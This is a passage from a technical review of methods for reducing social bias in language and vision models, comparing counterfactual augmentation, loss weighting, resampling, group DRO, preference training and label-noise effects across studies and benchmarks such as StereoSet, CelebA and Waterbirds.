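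The two gaps can point in opposite directions. In the simple classifier, female pastors were 1.3 points more likely than male pastors to get the right label, but changing the pronouns from male to female made the right label 8.8 points less likely. Correcting one gap can then make the other worse. This happened with a BERT model trained to detect toxic comments on Jigsaw. After ordinary training, the model detected toxic comments about women 2.8 points less often than toxic comments about men. With loss weighting, it detected them 2.1 points more often. Changing the gender words from male to female raised the detection rate by 2.3 points after ordinary training and by 4.9 points with weighting. CDA combined with weighting brought the two gaps to 0.6 and 1.1 points.

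They chose that combination after trying others that worked less well on this dataset. In it, every counterfactual example had a weight of 1. Giving each counterfactual the same weight as its original produced a smaller causal gap in the share of comments flagged but a larger statistical gap.

Better counterfactual examples may partly replace weighting. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) used model-generated text instead of swapping words from a list. Adding this text to a set of biographies narrowed the gap in true positive rates between men and women more than deleting overt gender markers did, and slightly improved accuracy. This fits the idea that word lists miss many cues to gender.

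### Resampling by measured bias in safety classifiers

Safety classifiers screen what people type into a chatbot and what it replies. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) combines the scores of three existing classifiers using a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. It balances the training data with counterfactual examples, then resamples them according to the bias of a first version of the model. This is much closer to CSD than weighting by label counts is.

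The researchers calculated an error L for each subgroup. On safe text, L is the average score for the harm in question, such as hate. On unsafe text, L is 1 minus the average score. They then drew extra examples from each subgroup in proportion to e^(βL), where β controls how strongly the sampling favours the subgroups with the largest errors, and added them to the balanced dataset for training.

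The method reduced the variation in scores between counterfactual versions of the same text by 66% for hate and 62% for violence. A request for advice to give someone who was coming out as gay had a hate score of 0.50 before debiasing and 0.02 after. However, the comparison model used the original data without counterfactual examples, so these figures combine the effects of balancing and resampling.

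A smaller experiment comes closer to separating the two. Sturman and colleagues varied β and measured the largest difference in average score between subgroups on unsafe text about sexual orientation. The next table shows this gap alongside an illustrative calculation of how β affects the sampling. The calculation assumes two subgroups whose errors differ by 0.12.

| β | Extra examples from the worse subgroup | Measured gap |
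|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.122 |
| 10 | 77% | 0.118 |
| 50 | over 99% | 0.074 |
| 100 | almost all | 0.075 |
| 500 | almost all | 0.070 |

At β = 1, the sampling is nearly even, so this row reasonably approximates balanced data without bias-based resampling. Resampling reduced the gap by about 40%, but only when almost all the extra examples came from the worse subgroup. Moderate resampling barely helped. This is evidence that measured bias can guide resampling. However, the experiment covers only one type of identity and uses a random forest, which doesn't learn by the gradient steps described in the theory of fine-tuning.

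The balance between safe and unsafe text also mattered, because correcting errors on one label can create much larger errors on the other. When the extra safe examples had a weight of 0.01, scores for safe text varied about 21 times as much between counterfactual versions as in the comparison model. With a weight of 1 and everything else unchanged, they varied 30% less than in the comparison model.

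### High loss does not mean a strong stereotype

Measuring bias requires knowing which groups to compare. Some methods avoid this by focusing on the examples with the highest loss. They belong to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst-case loss over some set instead of the average loss. In group DRO, the worst case is the group with the highest average loss. A simpler version uses only the k highest losses in each batch.

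*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) adapted DRO to debiasing. Its method, RobustDebias, uses a small neural network to sort sentences into six groups by their internal representations, then trains the language model on the highest losses within the groups. The sorting gives extra weight to types of bias that are rare in the data. The training text came from HolisticBias, a collection of template sentences about people with various characteristics, and the model had to fill in a hidden noun such as "dads".

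They measured bias with StereoSet, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used for their stereotype scores, where 50% is neutral and higher scores are more stereotyped. These are the results after training on 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion:

| Training on | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 59.2 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 62.4 |
| Highest losses in each batch | 65.9 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.9 |
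| Highest losses within learned groups | 53.3 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| RobustDebias | 52.3 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 55.9 |

RobustDebias had the best score for all four models, and again on two larger mixtures of data. Much of the improvement came from an earlier method, training on high losses within learned groups. Adding information about the type of bias improved the scores by only 0.3 to 1.1 points. The paper's main text describes a single fine-tuning run per method, but its appendix describes an average over five seeds, so it's hard to judge whether differences this small are reliable.

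When BERT trained on the examples with the highest losses in each batch, it scored 65.9, which is worse than the 59.2 from ordinary training. The score also rose on one of the larger mixtures, from 61.5 to 68.5. Selecting high losses reduced bias in the other ten comparisons, so the approach often works but can fail badly.

Loss measures how surprising the answer is, and an answer can be surprising for reasons unrelated to bias. Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "I met some middle-aged ___" and gives 20 nouns, including "dads" and "moms", a probability of 0.05 each. The loss is log 20 = 3.0 whichever of them is correct. In "The nurse said that ___ was tired", the model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" a probability of 0.2, so the loss is 0.22 for "she" and 1.61 for "he". A method that selects examples with high loss would choose the sentence about middle-aged people over either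 version of the nurse sentence, even though the model has no preference between men and women in the sentence it chooses.

The difference between the two losses measures the stereotype, and it is zero in the first case and 1.39 in the second. Computing this difference requires a counterfactual example. A sentence can also have a high loss because it contains a rare word, and extra training on that sentence will not make the model fairer.

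Zayed and colleagues tested this distinction by keeping all the original comments and adding counterfactual examples in order of either the gender equity score or the model's error. Ranking by the gender equity score improved demographic parity faster than ranking by error in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. In the sixth, RoBERTa on Wikipedia, the two rankings did about equally well because they selected many of the same examples.

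The groups in RobustDebias do not solve this problem either. They can separate sentences about religion from sentences about gender, but giving all sentences about gender more weight doesn't favour the counter-stereotypical ones. The method also probably does more to choose between groups than between the examples inside them. Gandhi and colleagues used batches of 32 sentences and kept the six with the highest losses in each group. With six groups of equal size, each would have only about five sentences, so the method would keep them all.

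### Preference training can push past neutral

The case for bias-based weights is stronger in preference training than in ordinary fine-tuning. A common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and trains the model to favour one over the other. For debiasing, the preferred answer is the counter-stereotypical one. Let m be how far the log-odds have moved towards the preferred answer since training began. The loss is

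−log σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and β is a constant, often 0.1 (this is unrelated to the β in the safety-classifier study). The gradient's pull on the log-odds is β × σ(−βm).

At the start, m is zero for every pair, so the pull is β/2 whether the stereotype is strong or weak. Ordinary fine-tuning corrects large errors more strongly from the first step, but DPO measures progress relative to the starting model, so the initial bias cancels out of m.

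DPO also does not stop at neutral. Suppose a model prefers "she" to "he" for a nurse by four to one. It reaches even odds when m = log 4 = 1.39, but the pull toward "he" is still at 93% of its initial strength, so the model goes on to prefer "he". Fine-tuning on equal numbers of "he" and "she" would exert no pull at even odds.

Another stereotype that starts at only 1.1 to one reaches neutral when m = 0.095. The pull on both stereotypes is almost the same, so if the pairs don't affect each other, the weak one reaches neutral about 15 times sooner. By the time the strong one reaches neutral, the weak one has reversed to nearly four to one. A developer could prevent this by weighting the pairs by measured bias, or by dropping each pair once the model treats both answers alike.

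Liu and colleagues saw the expected overall pattern when they trained Llama3-8B on the StereoSet data. Ordinary fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotyped and counter-stereotypical sentences rarely pushed the overall score below 50%. With DPO, the score kept falling as training continued, so reaching 50% required careful control of the settings. They reported only the overall score for this comparison, so we can't tell whether the weaker biases reversed first.

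The BiasUnlearn method has several safeguards against reversal besides checking the scores during training. One is to mix a few counter-stereotypical sentences into the set that the model is unlearning, so that part of the training pulls the other way. After 1,000 steps on GPT-2 Large, the full method had a stereotype score of 53.7%. The score fell to 44.7% without these mixed-in sentences, and to 43.1% without the penalty for changing predictions on unrelated text. Without the separate training on counter-stereotypical sentences, the stereotype score was 47.6%, but the model's language score fell from 93 to 58, which means it often preferred meaningless sentences to sensible ones.

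Whether a model counts as neutral also depends on the test. Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B only on counter-stereotypical sentences and evaluated it on StereoSet and on CrowS-Pairs, a similar benchmark with different sentences. Its gender score fell from 75% to 69% on StereoSet, so the model was still clearly biased, but from 60% to 40% on CrowS-Pairs, well past neutral. Weights based on the StereoSet result would therefore correct the model much further in the same direction, while weights based on the CrowS-Pairs result would correct it in the opposite direction.

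### Choosing which stereotypes to train on

Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, select stereotypes instead of individual sentences. They used a language model to extract 3,953 short descriptions from two bias datasets, such as the idea that women lack technical ability. Each has a fair counterpart that attributes the quality to individuals instead of a gender. For each training context, their method picks several descriptions one at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

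α × similarity to the context − (1 − α) × similarity to the closest description already chosen

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The first part favours relevant stereotypes and the second avoids near-duplicates. Neither part considers how strongly the model holds the stereotype, so Acmite aims for wide coverage and leaves any adjustment for bias to the loss.

During training, the model predicts each answer twice, once with a stereotype in the prompt and once without. The loss includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. If adding a stereotype changes the probability of "she" from 0.50 to 0.80, the divergence is 0.193. If it changes the probability only to 0.55, the divergence is 0.005. The first change is six times as large but has almost 40 times the penalty, so the stereotypes that affect the model most contribute most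 to this part of the loss.

The first term in the loss can miss stereotypes the model has already absorbed. If the probability of "she" is 0.80 without any prompting, stating the stereotype might raise it only to 0.85, for a penalty of 0.008. A second term is meant to address this by comparing the model's predictions after the stereotype with its predictions after the fair counterpart. On Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the full method improved eight bias and language measures by an average of 23%. The improvement was 18% without the second term and 2% without the first. These tests all used the same training data, so they don't show whether the choice of stereotypes made a difference.

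The effect on two standard benchmarks was modest, and all three models remained some way from the ideal of 50%:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, before → after | StereoSet, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.1 → 55.6 | 67.5 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.5 → 56.3 | 67.5 → 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4 → 59.4 | 70.7 → 68.1 |

Qwen3-4B's results also show how much a bias score can depend on the form of the question. Before debiasing, the model had a StereoSet score of 67.5%, but its bias was 0.14 (zero is ideal) on BBQ, a test that asks questions about people in ambiguous situations. A developer who based the example weights on BBQ would have found almost nothing to correct.

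Lan and colleagues also tested BiasDPO, an existing preference-training method. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's StereoSet score by only 0.5 points, while the model's average on three tests of general ability fell from 75.5 to 67.5. By contrast, the DPO run that pushed Llama3-8B's score towards 50% and beyond had trained on sentence pairs like StereoSet's. Preference training can evidently overshoot on biases similar to those in its training data but have little effect on others.

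To protect general ability, Acmite stores the debiasing changes in a separate LoRA adapter and switches it on only when a question resembles one of the stereotypes. On Phi-4-mini, leaving the adapter always on lowered the GSM8K mathematics score from 81.2 to 77.7. With selective use, a developer could train the adapter for longer without damaging the model's answers to unrelated questions, so there is less reason to get the most out of a short run.

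## Weighting and resampling on group-robustness benchmarks

Most controlled comparisons of weighting and resampling come from research on group robustness, which studies models that do well on average but badly on some groups. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the model must decide whether a person has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 24,267 blond people in the training set are men, so the model can lower its loss by treating maleness as evidence against blond hair. An ordinary model can classify 96% of people correctly and still miss more than half of the blond men.

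Four benchmarks appear in most of these studies:

| Benchmark | Task | Misleading feature | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Gender | 1,387 blond men out of 162,770 people |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | 56 waterbirds on land out of 4,795 birds |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of an identity, such as a religion | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity out of 269,038 |
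| MultiNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Negation words | 1,521 implied sentences with a negation out of 206,175 pairs |

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst.

In these benchmarks, the model learns the shortcut from unbalanced training data, whereas in social debiasing the model already has a bias from pretraining and the fine-tuning data are balanced. Many of the methods tested on the benchmarks only try to make the groups count equally, which would leave a balanced dataset unchanged. Methods that set weights from the model's own errors are closer to bias-based weighting, because they can weight examples differently even when the groups are balanced.

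### Equal groups compared with error-based weights

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, compares three ways of using group labels:

- **Subsampling** cuts every group to the size of the smallest one.
- **Resampling** keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often. The paper calls this reweighting, although it leaves the loss unchanged.
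- **Group DRO** weights the loss, giving more weight to the groups with the largest current error.

The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of each method's best combination.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
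| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Resampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, it averages 81.3%, the same as resampling and slightly less than subsampling's 82.2%. Adjusting group weights in response to the model's errors therefore usually gave no improvement over counting the groups equally.

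Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because few of its sentences contain a negation, so the shortcut is weak. Forcing the groups to be equal then does more harm than good, while group DRO can make a milder correction. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, also found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. Equal groups are therefore not always best, but here the better mixture gave the common groups a larger share of the data than equal balancing would.

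The choice of settings mattered more than the choice among these three methods. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, subsampling lost 10 points, group DRO lost 15 and resampling lost 17. A developer who stops debiasing when general accuracy peaks could make a similar mistake.

### Why repeated examples can make things worse

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models until the models almost fitted their training data. They balanced classes instead of groups, so blond and non-blond people counted equally in CelebA. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell sharply as training continued, whether they weighted the loss or drew the smaller class more often. By the end, worst-group accuracy was no better than without balancing.

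They think the models memorised the rarest examples. Balancing the groups repeats those examples even more often. One pass through CelebA then draws about 40,700 images from each of the four groups, so each image of a blond man appears about 29 times on average, while more than half of the images of non-blond women do not appear at all. After 20 passes, the model has trained on each image of a blond man almost 600 times and can recognise it without learning what blond hair looks like on men in general.

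Hill and colleagues confirmed that balancing by group can cause the same collapse. Loss weighting and resampling both failed on CelebA and CivilComments. Loss weighting also failed on MultiNLI and slightly hurt performance on Waterbirds, but Hill and colleagues report no such decline for resampling on either dataset. Resampling therefore has a small advantage over loss weighting, as the theory of gradient noise would predict.

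Dropping examples from the larger groups avoids the repetition. When Idrissi and colleagues trained without early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters, subsampling lost only 1.5 points, compared with 12 for resampling and 10 for group DRO. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* reports a worst-group error of 15.1% on CelebA for a large model trained on a subsample, against 25.6% for a small model trained with weights. Larger models did better with subsampling but worse with weighting.

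However, dropping data by class can remove the examples that matter most. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so dropping landbirds until the classes are equal cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues found that this lowered worst-group accuracy. They instead dropped part of the larger class and sampled the smaller class more often to correct the remaining imbalance. This combination beat dropping, repeating and weighting on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with worst-group accuracies of 81.1% and 77.6%. On CelebA, dropping alone was best, at 74.1%.

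In counter-stereotype debiasing (CSD), the loss weights are more likely than the resampling to cause memorisation, because the resampling shows each image at most twice per pass. The collapse took a long time to develop, though, and LaBonte and colleagues note that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent it.

### Retraining a biased model on balanced data

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method from this literature, closely resembles equal-weight fine-tuning of a biased model. Developers train a model on unbalanced data, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer from scratch on a balanced set. Despite the method's name, every example in the balanced set has the same weight.

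Weighting or resampling often works well. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of DFR that raises worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 80.7% on CelebA. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy barely changes, going from 58.6% to 58.0%.

Hill and colleagues varied the group balance in both stages of training. Retraining the last layer improved results significantly only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original training data. A model retrained with a given balance did about as well as one trained with that balance from the beginning, so the bias from the first stage had little lasting effect.

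This is evidence that balanced data can correct a biased model. But the method erases the last layer before retraining it, which removes any bias stored there. Fine-tuning a vision-language model starts from the biased parameters and usually stops early, so more of the original bias can remain.

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, also start with a biased model, but they leave its parameters unchanged. Their method learns which parts of the network to remove, using a loss that gives more weight to examples that go against the shortcut. One of their tests uses pictures of handwritten digits in which the background colour matches the digit 99% of the time. With ten digits, the weights are:

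- matching colour: 1 / (10 × 0.99) = 0.10
- other colours: 9 / (10 × 0.01) = 90

A digit with an unusual background therefore counts almost 900 times as much as one with the usual background. On a test set without the shortcut, these weights raised the pruned network's accuracy from 91.9% to 96.0%. A second part of the loss, meant to hide colour information, added only 0.1 points.

These weights depend on how common each combination is, not on how biased the model is. If every colour were equally common with every digit, the formula would give every example a weight of 1. The experiment shows that balance can remove much of the bias from a trained model, but it doesn't test whether weights should go beyond balancing the data. It also doesn't compare weighting with resampling.

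### Giving more weight to a model's mistakes

Weighting by group requires someone to label the groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this for the training data by using a first model's mistakes. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train a model for a limited time and list the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a second model on the same data, with each listed example repeated a fixed number of times.

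Training of the first model has to stop early. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 passes through the data. If training stops too soon, the model's mistakes are weak evidence about the shortcut, but if it goes on too long, the model memorises the exceptions and makes few mistakes.

JTT raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Much of this advantage disappeared when Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely for good settings. Ordinary training then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, while JTT reached 85.6% and 75.6%. Over all four benchmarks, JTT beat ordinary training by 0.6 points, while drawing each class equally often, which also needs no group labels during training, beat it by 2.7 points.

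One of JTT's own experiments suggests that its results don't support scoring individual examples. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues replaced every listed example in Waterbirds with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they instead removed all waterbirds on water backgrounds from the list, it fell to 80.7%. Accuracy depended on how many examples came from each group rather than on which ones the model had misclassified.

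The same seems to be true of AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the model gets wrong. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the weight is proportional to e^(−γp), where γ controls the strength. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.1 counts about five times as much as one at p = 0.9. Hill and colleagues argue that AFR works mainly because these weights make the groups more equal.

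*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) compares training on difficult examples with training on equal groups more directly, using small subsets of the data. With 5% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% for a random subset, 68.5% for the most difficult examples and 88.6% for a random subset with equal groups. On another dataset, worst-group accuracy was 5% for the most difficult 5% of examples, compared with 78% for a random subset.

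These results are a problem for the claim that individual examples need their own weights, but less so for CSD, which scores groups. Individual scores may still matter more for social bias, because a model's stereotypes can vary between sentences in ways that four broad groups would not capture.

### Sampling that changes during training

A method can also adjust its sampling as the model changes. *FairBatch* (Roh et al., 2020) treats this as two nested problems. The inner one is ordinary training on the current mixture of groups, while the outer one adjusts that mixture to reduce the remaining unfairness. The paper reports that FairBatch matches or beats earlier methods on accuracy, fairness and running time.

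*Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) explains how FairBatch adjusts the mix of training examples. If the model is less accurate on male nurses than on female nurses, FairBatch draws more examples of male nurses in the next round, and it moves the mixture back if the difference reverses. This avoids the problem with fixed weights, which keep correcting for a bias after it has gone.

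The adjustment uses only the direction of the gap, not its size, so a large gap and a small one change the mixture by the same amount in each round. For example, if male nurses start at 50% and their share rises by 5 points per pass, reaching 70% takes four passes. Over a long run, a strong stereotype gets more correction because the gap lasts longer. In a fine-tuning run of two or three passes, strong and weak stereotypes might get almost the same correction, unless the steps are larger or more frequent.

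Frequently updating which examples get extra weight can lower worst-group accuracy if the updates follow individual mistakes. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues updated JTT's list during the second stage on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes, but 77.1% with one every 10. They also tested a method that always trains on the examples with the highest current loss. It sometimes gave extra weight to as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, while JTT's fixed list contained almost 90% of them.

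Updating the weights may still be reasonable for CSD, because skew is an average over many images and so should change more smoothly than a list of mistakes.

### How wrong labels mislead these methods

Methods that favour high losses also favour wrong labels, and even weighting by group can fail if the smallest group fills up with errors.

Suppose someone randomly flips 10% of the labels in Waterbirds. About 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land are now labeled as waterbirds, while about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land keep their correct label. Of the roughly 400 pictures now labeled as waterbirds on land, about seven out of eight show landbirds. Giving this group more weight mostly teaches the model to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

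Jo and colleagues compared group DRO and AFR with their own method, POTER, and with KNN-RAD, which uses similar examples to correct labels before retraining the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Labels flipped | Group DRO | AFR | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 58.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
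| 30% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

The methods ranked similarly on CelebA, where group DRO fell from 89.3% to 54.8% and POTER from 90.4% to 78.2%. The comparison does not include ordinary training with wrong labels, so it doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the weights. POTER's smaller decline does show that wrong labels need not do as much harm as they did with group DRO.

POTER sets its weights by comparing the training data with a small, correctly labelled reference set made up mainly of the rare groups, without using the loss. The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. Each example gets a score f for how much extra weight on it would increase that movement, and its weight is proportional to e^(−f/τ), where τ controls how much the weights vary. A landbird labelled "waterbird" looks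 unlike the real waterbirds in the reference set, so it gets a low weight.

The weights vary a lot within groups. For waterbirds on land, the middle half of the weights range from 0.91 to 16.07. This is the best evidence from these benchmarks that individual weights can help, at least when some labels are wrong. With clean labels, POTER did no better than KNN-RAD on Waterbirds, and the main comparisons omit a version that gives every example its group's average weight.

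Wrong labels do less harm to group weights when the data are balanced. If a dataset has equal numbers of male and female nurses and doctors, and 10% of the job labels are flipped, 90% of the images labelled as male nurses are still correct. Selecting examples by their individual losses remains risky, however. If the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.3 for a real male nurse and 0.05 for a male doctor mislabelled as a nurse, their losses are 1.2 and 3.0. A method that selects high-loss examples would choose the mislabelled doctor first.

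The errors may also be concentrated in the counter-stereotypical examples. Image generators draw some of these poorly, as Howard and colleagues saw with male midwives. If many pictures labelled "male midwife" actually show women, a method that gives them more weight could strengthen the bias it is meant to remove. When Jo and colleagues introduced errors only in the rare groups and raised the error rate there from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD fell from 88.1% to 7.5% on Waterbirds, while POTER still reached 78.3%.

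Choosing too many correctly labelled examples does much less harm than choosing mislabelled ones. The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged about twice as many examples as the rare groups of Waterbirds contain. Rebalancing with these flags still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, though this was a single run on one dataset. Checking the labels of heavily weighted examples is therefore probably more useful than trying to identify exactly which examples belong to the rare groups.

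### Which remedy does better

If the data are unbalanced and training is long, dropping examples from the larger groups is the safest choice, as long as enough remain. Repeating examples or weighting their loss can do equally well with early stopping and careful tuning. Repeating examples is slightly more stable than weighting, but none of the studies shows that it reliably produces a fairer model when both are well tuned.

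Weighting schemes can do little when the smallest group has almost no examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes tests with only two validation examples for each rare group. On one artificial dataset, average accuracy across groups was 51.1% before correction, 52.1% with DFR and 61.3% with group DRO. Another method reached 94.5%, so much higher accuracy was possible. Having so few validation examples also made it hard to tell which version of a model was best.

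In balanced counterfactual data the groups are the same size, so the main reason for dropping images doesn't apply. Moderate group weights are also unlikely to cause memorisation in a short run. Even a weight of 18, which CSD can assign to a neglected group, would be roughly like showing each image 54 times over three passes, compared with almost 600 times for the blond men in CelebA. But CMSC has so few images for each combination of attributes and concept that weights that large would still make the result depend on a small number of images. Limiting the weights and measuring bias on separate images to decide when to stop training would reduce that risk.

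## Other reasons balanced fine-tuning falls short

If bias remains because all examples are weighted equally, it should keep shrinking with more training, and shrink faster with extra weight on the most biased groups. But bias can also remain for reasons that weighting doesn't address. The data may contain unbalanced cues to gender or race, many of the counterfactual examples may be faulty, and some of the improvement credited to balancing may come from fine-tuning on any data. Changing the weights will help less if these explanations account for much of the problem.

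Other explanations can also be true. Some groups may be harder to learn than others, associations may change more slowly than other kinds of bias, and the training loss may lack a term that rewards fairness. In each case, weighting examples unequally could still help.

### Cues that nobody balanced

Parts of a photograph other than the person can reveal the person's gender. Wang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of children in pictures of cooking in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018). A dataset may have equal numbers of men and women cooking, but if children often appear in those pictures, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Because children appear more often with women, the model will then label too many women as cooking.

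"Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough" measures gender bias in image models trained to recognise objects in COCO photos and actions in imSitu photos. A second classifier guessed each person's gender from the image model's outputs, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, a classifier also guessed gender from the true labels, after enough random errors had been added to make the labels only as accurate as the model. The paper calls the difference between the two classifiers' accuracies bias amplification.

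| Training data | Images | Gender guessed from model | Gender guessed from labels | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 22,826 | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, all | 24,301 | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

Balancing made the COCO model's outputs less revealing, lowering the second classifier's accuracy from 20 points above chance to 13, but it did not reduce amplification. Some of the amplification may also come from the way Wang and colleagues measured it. The classifier received the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, which carry less information.

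A test that blacked out a box around each person in COCO gives better evidence for hidden cues. Amplification fell from 9.9 points to 5.3, so more than half of it remained even when the person was hidden.

Bias-based weights do little about such cues, as a small example shows. Take 400 photos, with 100 each of women cooking, men cooking, women doing something else and men doing something else. Children appear in 60 of the photos of women cooking, 20 of men cooking, 30 of the other photos of women and 10 of the other photos of men. Suppose the model can detect only whether there is a child. With unlimited training, it learns that the probability of cooking is 80/120 = 67% with a child and 120/280 = 43% without one. It therefore gives photos of women an average cooking probability of 54% and photos of men 46%, even though the data are balanced.

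Counter-stereotype debiasing (CSD) would set the weights at 0.93 for women cooking and 1.08 for men cooking, and the reverse for the other photos. Retraining with these weights narrows the gap only from 7.1 points to 6.4. As the gap narrows, the weights move back towards 1, so repeating the process leaves a gap of about 6.5 points. This weakening of the weights is harmless when the bias comes from pretraining and disappears once corrected, but a cue that stays in the data needs a permanent correction. Closing the gap in this example would take fixed weights in a ratio of five to one. The presence of a child would then no longer predict cooking, and the model could only guess. A real model could switch to better cues, such as pans, so strong fixed weights might work better than they do here.

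Wang and colleagues had more success by removing information about gender from the model's internal representation. They trained a critic to detect gender in that representation, and trained the model to recognise objects while making the critic fail. On the balanced data, this cut amplification from 10.4 points to 2.5 for COCO and from 21.6 to 4.6 for imSitu. It also lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false labels, by about 4 points.

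In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) give two conditions that together guarantee, in theory, that balancing is enough. First, among examples with the same label, the features the model should use are unrelated to the attribute. Second, given those features, nothing else in the example helps predict the label.

The experiment testing this used handwritten digits. The model had to decide whether a digit was below or above 5, and each image had a band of red or blue noise as its "attribute". The table gives results on test images without the misleading links.

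| Training images | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, with a second cue | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, with colour tied to both attribute and digit | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The second cue was a green cross whose position was related to both the digit and the colour. In the last row, the attribute and the label were balanced, but the colour depended on both, so one colour appeared with only one of the two labels. The model apparently learned that association and got every image in the worst group wrong.

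The failure was milder on real photos. Training on a balanced subset of CelebA raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 31% to 67%, still 17 points below the overall accuracy of 84%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another feature is related to hair colour, but they could not identify it. They expect resampling that adapts during training to fail in the same situations, because it eventually settles on a fixed mixture. They say the changing mixture early in training might help the model separate the cues, but they did not test this.

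Hidden cues should matter less for generated counterfactual images than for ordinary photos or text with swapped pronouns, because the generated images keep most of the scene the same.

### Faulty counterfactuals

Balancing a dataset with counterfactuals assumes that each altered example is realistic and that its original label is still correct. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, checked this on ordinary text rather than made-up sentences. For each attribute, a reviewer judged whether a swapping program had correctly changed or correctly left alone each of 100 sentences. Simple word swapping was correct for 40% of sentences about gender, 23% about age and 6% about religion.

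A stricter version used a language model to check grammar and context, which raised these figures to 77%, 78% and 46%. But it rejected so many swaps that it hardly balanced the data for age and religion. For age, it changed 2% of the relevant sentences instead of 34%, and it reduced the imbalance by 6% instead of 85%. Gender words often appear in sentences that have nothing to do with gender, such as "The engineer said she would review the code". Writers usually mention age or religion only when it matters, so swapping those words is more likely to make the sentence false or odd.

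Parihar and colleagues designed Context-CDA to make the counterfactuals more natural. It swaps the gender words, then uses a larger language model to rewrite each sentence with more context. Finally, it removes the 30% of sentences with the highest semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's rephrasings of a sentence differ in meaning.

| Model | Measure | Before | CDA | Context-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
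| BERT | StereoSet bias (ideal 50%) | 60.0% | 58.6% | 57.8% |
| BERT | Language score | 79.9 | 68.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2 | StereoSet bias (ideal 50%) | 63.2% | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| GPT-2 | Language score | 77.5 | 69.6 | 75.3 |

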